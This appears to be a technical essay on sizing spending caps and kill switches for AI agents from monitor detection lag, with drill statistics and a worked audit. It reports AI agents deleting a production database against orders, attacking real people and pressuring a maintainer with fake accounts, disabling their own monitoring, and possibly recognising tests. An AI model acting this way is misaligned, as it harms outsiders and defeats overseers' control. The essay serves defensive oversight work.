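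When quantities are large, a small counting error can hide a large loss. Cochran estimates that a plant extracting plutonium from used fuel measures what passes through it with an error of 0.5–1%. At a large commercial plant, enough plutonium for a bomb could disappear within that error in about a month. An agent that handles millions of dollars a day could hide a large theft in the same way, so the operator might have to split the accounts into smaller parts and count each one separately.

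### Limits and deadlines for AI agents today

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automated trading firms to have monitoring systems that produce real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. After an alert, they have to act "as soon as possible", so the five-second deadline covers detection but not the whole response.

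Guidance for AI agents is looser. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends automatic isolation within minutes of detection and warns that an agent may continue for hours if a person has to act first. The software should save a copy of the agent's memory and pending work, then revoke its credentials, then alert the systems that depend on it. Stopping the program without revoking the credentials isn't enough, because someone could restart the agent with the same permissions. In the running example, if stopping the agent takes five minutes, it can take three or four more actions, which would permit a cap of about $600.

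SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. This limits the delay after an interaction ends, but not how long an agent can misbehave during one. If an agent goes wrong at the start of a two-hour session, the review may come after the damage is done. OpenAI says a faster version could eventually check actions before they take effect.

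High bills have made spending caps common. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months, and calls for a ceiling set before each run. It also describes limits that existed only as instructions. In July 2025, an agent acknowledged an order not to touch a production database, then deleted it during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze, just as nothing at Knight enforced the $2 million ceiling.

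None of this guidance derives the size of a cap from a measured lag. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, comes closest to a method for deciding where limits belong. It ties the need for real-time detection to the stakes of an action, whether the action can be reversed, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its design enables it to do. For example, handling financial data raises the stakes, and deleting records is irreversible. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than an agent that follows a fixed procedure.

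The report doesn't turn these factors into times or amounts, but they match up quite well with the instruments above. For reversible actions with low stakes, an alarm and a daily total are probably enough. Small payments are hard to reverse but easy to cap. A large change to a database that has a separate backup can go ahead under a hold. Deleting the backup itself needs approval, however well the agent has behaved. Affordances also affect the lag, because an agent with many tools can move from a suspicious step to a harmful one before the monitor has processed much of its activity.

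### Is detection too late?

Some security writers conclude that operators should control what agents execute instead of relying on detection. Security Boulevard's *Controlling AI Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that agents act so fast that an alert arrives after the action is complete, and a review after its consequences are in place. On this view, detection only explains what happened.

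This is plainly right about single destructive acts. It is also right about fast agents with slow responders, because an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds can take 200 more actions during even a five-minute response.

Most serious incidents involve more than one action. Prevention limits the harm from each action, and detection limits how many actions the agent takes. With a $280 cap per action and no alarm, the agent in the running example could do $280,000 of harm every day until somebody noticed. A total budget would stop it sooner, but whoever renews the budget needs evidence from monitoring that the agent is behaving.

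Prevention also requires the operator to know in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent that uses a permitted tool for a bad purpose stays within its permissions, and one that finds someone else's credential may avoid the cap. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that a monitor that reacts to an agent's uncertainty won't stop an agent that is confident but wrong. The paper therefore requires both a ceiling on each action and a kill switch, and treats neither as a substitute for the other.

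The dispute matters less if the monitor reads each action before it runs, because detection can then prevent the harm. The agent has to wait for every check, so operators can reserve checks for actions that are expensive or irreversible and let the rest proceed under caps.

### What limits cost

A cap costs money every day, whereas incidents are rare. If misbehaviour begins once in a million actions, the agent in the running example has one incident about every 1,000 days. With a one-hour response and no cap, that incident costs $57,000 on average, or $57 a day. A $280 cap that doesn't affect detection reduces this to $16 a day, saving $41 a day. If each legitimate action above the cap needs a $10 approval, the cap costs more than it saves once there are five such actions a day.

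An operator that can't afford to lose $57,000 at once may still want the cap, just as people buy insurance that costs more than the average claim. At 50 approvals a day, though, the cap would cost $500 a day, and an automatic stop that allowed a higher cap would almost certainly be cheaper.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) limits total spending using a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb. Under certain assumptions about diminishing returns, they showed that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the database with an expected loss of $500 a day, the limit would be $185 a day, or 18 approvals. The rule is a useful warning against overspending, but it fits gradual improvements better than controls that are either present or absent. Paying $250 a day for approvals that prevent the whole $500 loss would break the rule and still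 be worthwhile.

*Teaming Up with AI* notes that an agent that reaches its usage limit halfway through a job may waste everything it has spent so far. Warning the agent about its remaining budget can help it finish within the limit, but the limit has to hold even if the agent ignores the warning.

Chen measured the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Three language models proposed actions in four database scenarios, and Chen replayed each of the 360 recorded runs through a gate with different budgets. Every risky action used up budget in proportion to the loss it might cause. At a budget of 5,250 units, the gate allowed no risky actions, useful or not, so there was no loss. At 6,250, it allowed some edits but no destructive actions, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, the rate of destructive actions rose to 53% and the average loss to $947, nearly as much as with no gate at all.

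The jump came because deleting a table used about 6,400 units, so any larger budget allowed a deletion. An operator who gradually raises the total budget to get more useful work from an agent may therefore see only small losses until the budget is large enough to allow the worst single act. A separate rule for that act would let the operator raise the budget for everything else.

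## Testing whether a limit holds in use

If a loss limit depends on an alarm, it can't hold in every incident, because detection delay varies and has no maximum. In the running example, the cap of $280 per action keeps the loss within $20,000 in about 96 incidents out of 100. If an operator claims that its agent can lose no more than $20,000 before somebody stops it, anyone judging the claim should therefore first ask what share of incidents may exceed that limit. Only a total budget can make a limit hold in every incident, and only if the agent can't get around it.

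### Evidence to ask for

The operator should state which event it took as the onset. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The technical report, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, dates the start of the activity to 25 July, so the detection delay was about three days. An operator that counted from the first unusual transfer could report a much shorter delay for the same incident.

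The operator should also supply every measured delay, not just the mean, because a cap based on the mean would fail in about four incidents in ten.

Each measurement should end at the last of the agent's actions that the bank, database or other outside system accepted, and that system's own log is the best record of it. Actions that the agent requested before it was blocked may still be under way afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a successfully registered block "does not confirm that execution stopped".

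Finally, the cap has to sit in software that the agent can't change, because the agent may ignore an instruction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. They edited the summary that the model Claude Mythos 5 was using to keep track of its work. The edits made clear that its target was a real person, and a separate section told it not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

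A test of a spending cap should use the agent's own credentials to try to exceed the cap, raise it, and make the same payment by another route. One refused attempt is weak evidence that the cap holds, because an agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes single attempts from a long campaign. Suppose getting around a cap takes four steps, each with a one in ten chance of working. A single attempt at all four succeeds once in 10,000 times, but an agent that keeps its progress after each step needs about 40 tries at individual steps on average.

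### Inserting known misbehaviour

The most direct way to measure total lag is a *drill*, in which testers insert known misbehaviour into an agent's work and time how long it continues. They choose a harmless stand-in for the damage, such as a decoy customer record or a payment between two accounts that the operator owns. They pick the starting time at random and don't tell the responders. A script takes over from the agent and carries out the misbehaviour with the agent's credentials and at its usual pace. The loss is the total value of the actions that went through. Someone who knows about the drill should be ready to end it if it goes wrong.

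When the misbehaviour is scripted, the testers know exactly when it starts, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent chooses to misbehave. These drills measure how quickly the monitor and the staff react, but not how often the agent misbehaves.

Live drills take up responders' time, so an operator may not be able to run hundreds. It can instead measure detection times by replaying recorded misbehaviour through the monitor many times, and measure response times in a smaller number of live drills. It can then estimate the range of total delays by repeatedly adding a randomly chosen detection time to a randomly chosen response time. This works as long as the same busy periods don't slow both the monitor and the staff.

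### How many drills are enough

A drill fails if the loss exceeds the limit. If N independent drills all succeed, the highest failure rate ε that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

which is roughly 3/N. After 100 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Any failure raises the number required, as the table shows.

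| Failures seen | Drills needed to show a rate below 5% | Drills needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Accepting less confidence means fewer tests are needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, gives 45, 77 and 105 tests for the 5% column at 90% confidence.

A limit that meets its target can still be hard to verify. The $280 cap fails in about 4% of incidents by design, so an operator who ran 59 drills to show a failure rate below 5% would have only about one chance in ten of seeing no failures. It is more practical to run the 59 drills first and set the cap from the longest lag. The operator can be 95% confident that this lag is at least the 95th percentile. In the running example with an automatic stop, the longest of 59 lags would typically be 37 or 38 actions, which gives a cap of about $530.

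The operator should give the auditor the results of all its drills, including any run before it fixed a fault. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) studies when to let an agent act without approval, and calculates how long an agent takes to reach a clean run if every failure resets the count. An agent that fails one time in ten takes an average of 202 attempts to produce 29 clean results in a row. An auditor who saw only those 29 results would conclude that the agent fails less than 10% of the time.

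The same paper points out that the measured rate applies to work under review, but the operator needs the rate for work that isn't reviewed. Drills have the same problem if responders know one is under way, since they will probably answer faster than usual. The drills must also be independent, because 100 drills with the same responder in one afternoon are closer to one test of that responder than to 100 tests of the system.

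### Quiet hours and familiar misbehaviour

During drills at quiet times, there are usually no other alarms waiting and the responder is rested. In the earlier example of 400 agents, such drills would measure a response time of about 30 minutes instead of the usual three hours.

Weekday drills have a similar problem if few people work at night. Suppose an operator runs 90 drills in working hours, all successful, and ten at other times, of which four fail. The overall failure rate is 4%. But a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of all hours, so if misbehaviour is equally likely to begin at any hour, the better estimate is 0.76 × 40%, or about 30%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends weighting test results this way, by how often each situation occurs in use. Re-weighting can't make up for a lack of tests, and the 40% rate is very uncertain because it is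 based on only ten drills.

The same calculation applies to kinds of misbehaviour. Dubey's monitor was much better at catching agents stuck in loops than agents that had received the wrong document, so 300 successful drills with loops would be no evidence about wrong documents. An operator can estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by counting the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 40 past incidents include four such kinds, the chance is roughly 4/40, or 10%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

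### Whether tests resemble real misbehaviour

Measuring how often an agent misbehaves is harder than timing a drill, because the agent may act differently when it suspects a test. AISI (2026) published an investigation of its July incident on 23 October. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common this behaviour is.

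Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for newer Claude models: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and never for Opus 5.5. But the possibility of being in a test of whether they behave as intended also appeared much more often in the newer models' written reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may just be better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

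Suspicion can also make a test overstate the risk of attack, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For a separate assessment of incidents in its own tests, Anthropic built a simulation in which Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In another simulation, Opus 5's rate was 1%. The two simulations measure somewhat different acts, but I wouldn't use either rate as the chance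 that misbehaviour starts in ordinary work. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

Scripted drills avoid this problem, but the misbehaviour in them can still be too easy to detect. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, while claiming in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later ran a monitor that reads such reasoning over the records, and it would have missed the attack because it treated this claim as true. A script that carries out the same actions without the misleading reasoning would probably trigger an alarm sooner. Anthropic has published the transcript of the incident, so operators can replay the reasoning along with the actions.

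### Checking that the monitor still works

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A separate check is therefore needed to confirm that a monitor is still working properly.

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so it can look like a working monitor watching a well-behaved agent. False alarms give some reassurance that the monitor is running. If a working monitor raises one every ten days on average, it has only a 5% chance of raising none in 30 days. A silence that long therefore suggests the monitor has failed, but a misbehaving agent could have gone undetected for those 30 days.

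A better check is to send the monitor a known harmful example every hour and confirm that an alarm reaches the responder's phone. The operator should keep the example's score out of the live sum so that it doesn't cause false alarms later. A separate program should also compare the number of actions the monitor has scored with the number in the outside systems' logs, because even a working monitor can't score actions that never reach it. The agent must not have permission to change either check. With hourly examples, a failure can go unnoticed for up to an hour. At $280 per action, that could add nearly $12,000 to the loss from an incident that began just after the failure.

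### Incidents missing from the records

Records of past incidents are the most realistic evidence about detection delays, but they include only the incidents that somebody detected. Incidents with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing, so the recorded average is too low. Medical researchers face a similar problem with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

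Suppose a monitor catches seven incidents after an average of 15 actions. A monthly review then finds three more, which began an average of 15 days earlier. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the average delay across all ten incidents is about 4,500 actions, 300 times the average for the seven that the monitor caught.

The review also helps estimate how many incidents remain undetected. If it independently finds six of the seven incidents the monitor caught, it probably finds about 86% of all incidents. The three new incidents it found then suggest that the monitor missed three or four in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. The estimate is too low if the monitor and the review tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely if both rely on the same scores.

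Anthropic's search of its transcripts shows that an incident can go unrecorded for months. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was found in them in August. Any table of detection delays compiled on 30 July would have omitted this incident, which took about seven months to find. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

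That result offers only some reassurance, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still find four out of four one time in 16. The most recent months also tend to look better than they are, because incidents that take a long time to detect haven't been found yet. An operator comparing two periods should allow the same amount of time for late discoveries in both.

Reviewers need consistent instructions as well. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instructs them to describe what the agent visibly did, such as changing the wrong file, instead of guessing what it understood. It also tells them to treat a user's later correction or complaint as evidence of failure, which helps them find incidents that never affected the monitor's scores.

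### When to recalculate

The operator should recalculate the limit whenever one of its inputs changes. A new model can change the scores, the pace of work and the kinds of misbehaviour, so the operator should repeat the drills as well. New permissions can raise the harm from a single action or give the agent a way to do harm that the cap doesn't cover. Running more copies of the agent increases the harm done during the response, so each copy needs a lower cap. If the response team takes two hours instead of one, the cap for a single agent has to fall to about $175.

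Changes in the workload are easy to overlook. If harmless actions start to score 0.2 on average instead of 0, the CUSUM in the running example gives a false alarm about every 890 actions instead of every 10,000. Staff will soon notice the extra alarms. If new work lowers the scores of all actions, including harmful ones, by 0.2, the average detection delay rises from 15 actions to 23. False alarms also become rarer, so the monitor may appear to have improved.

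### A worked audit

The operator in the running example now has an automatic stop and a cap of $530 per action, and claims that no more than one incident in 20 will cost over $20,000. The monitor scores what the agent attempts, so the cap doesn't delay detection. The operator presents the results of 100 drills, all with recorded losses below $20,000. If the records are right, the failure rate is below about 3%.

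The auditor finds that every drill measured the delay from the first inserted action, as it should. The delays average 15 actions, and the longest, at 36, would cost about $19,000. Someone using the agent's credentials tries to pay $5,000 and then to raise the cap, and the payment system refuses both.

The auditor then compares each recorded stop with the payment system's log. The two match in 99 drills. In the other drill, the monitor raised the alarm after 14 payments and recorded a stop, with a loss of about $7,400. But the agent made another 42 payments before a responder cut off its access an hour later, so the real loss was 56 × $530, or about $29,700.

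One failure in 100 drills is consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.7%, so on the count alone the claim still holds, but only just. The cause of the failure is more serious. The payments in that drill went through an older interface, where the monitor could send an alert but couldn't stop the agent. OpenAI describes similar gaps in its own service, which can automatically stop some types of request, only sends alerts about others, and doesn't monitor one type at all.

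The older interface handles 20% of the agent's real work, but only one drill used it. At $530 per action, a one-hour response allows about $22,000 of harm even if the alarm sounds immediately, so every incident on that interface would exceed the limit. If misbehaviour is equally likely on both interfaces, the true failure rate is at least 20%.

The operator can move the work to the newer interface or lower the cap on the older one to $250, which allows for 38 actions before the alarm and 42 during the response. If the operator keeps using the older interface, it needs at least 59 successful drills on that interface, because 99 of the original 100 drills didn't use it.
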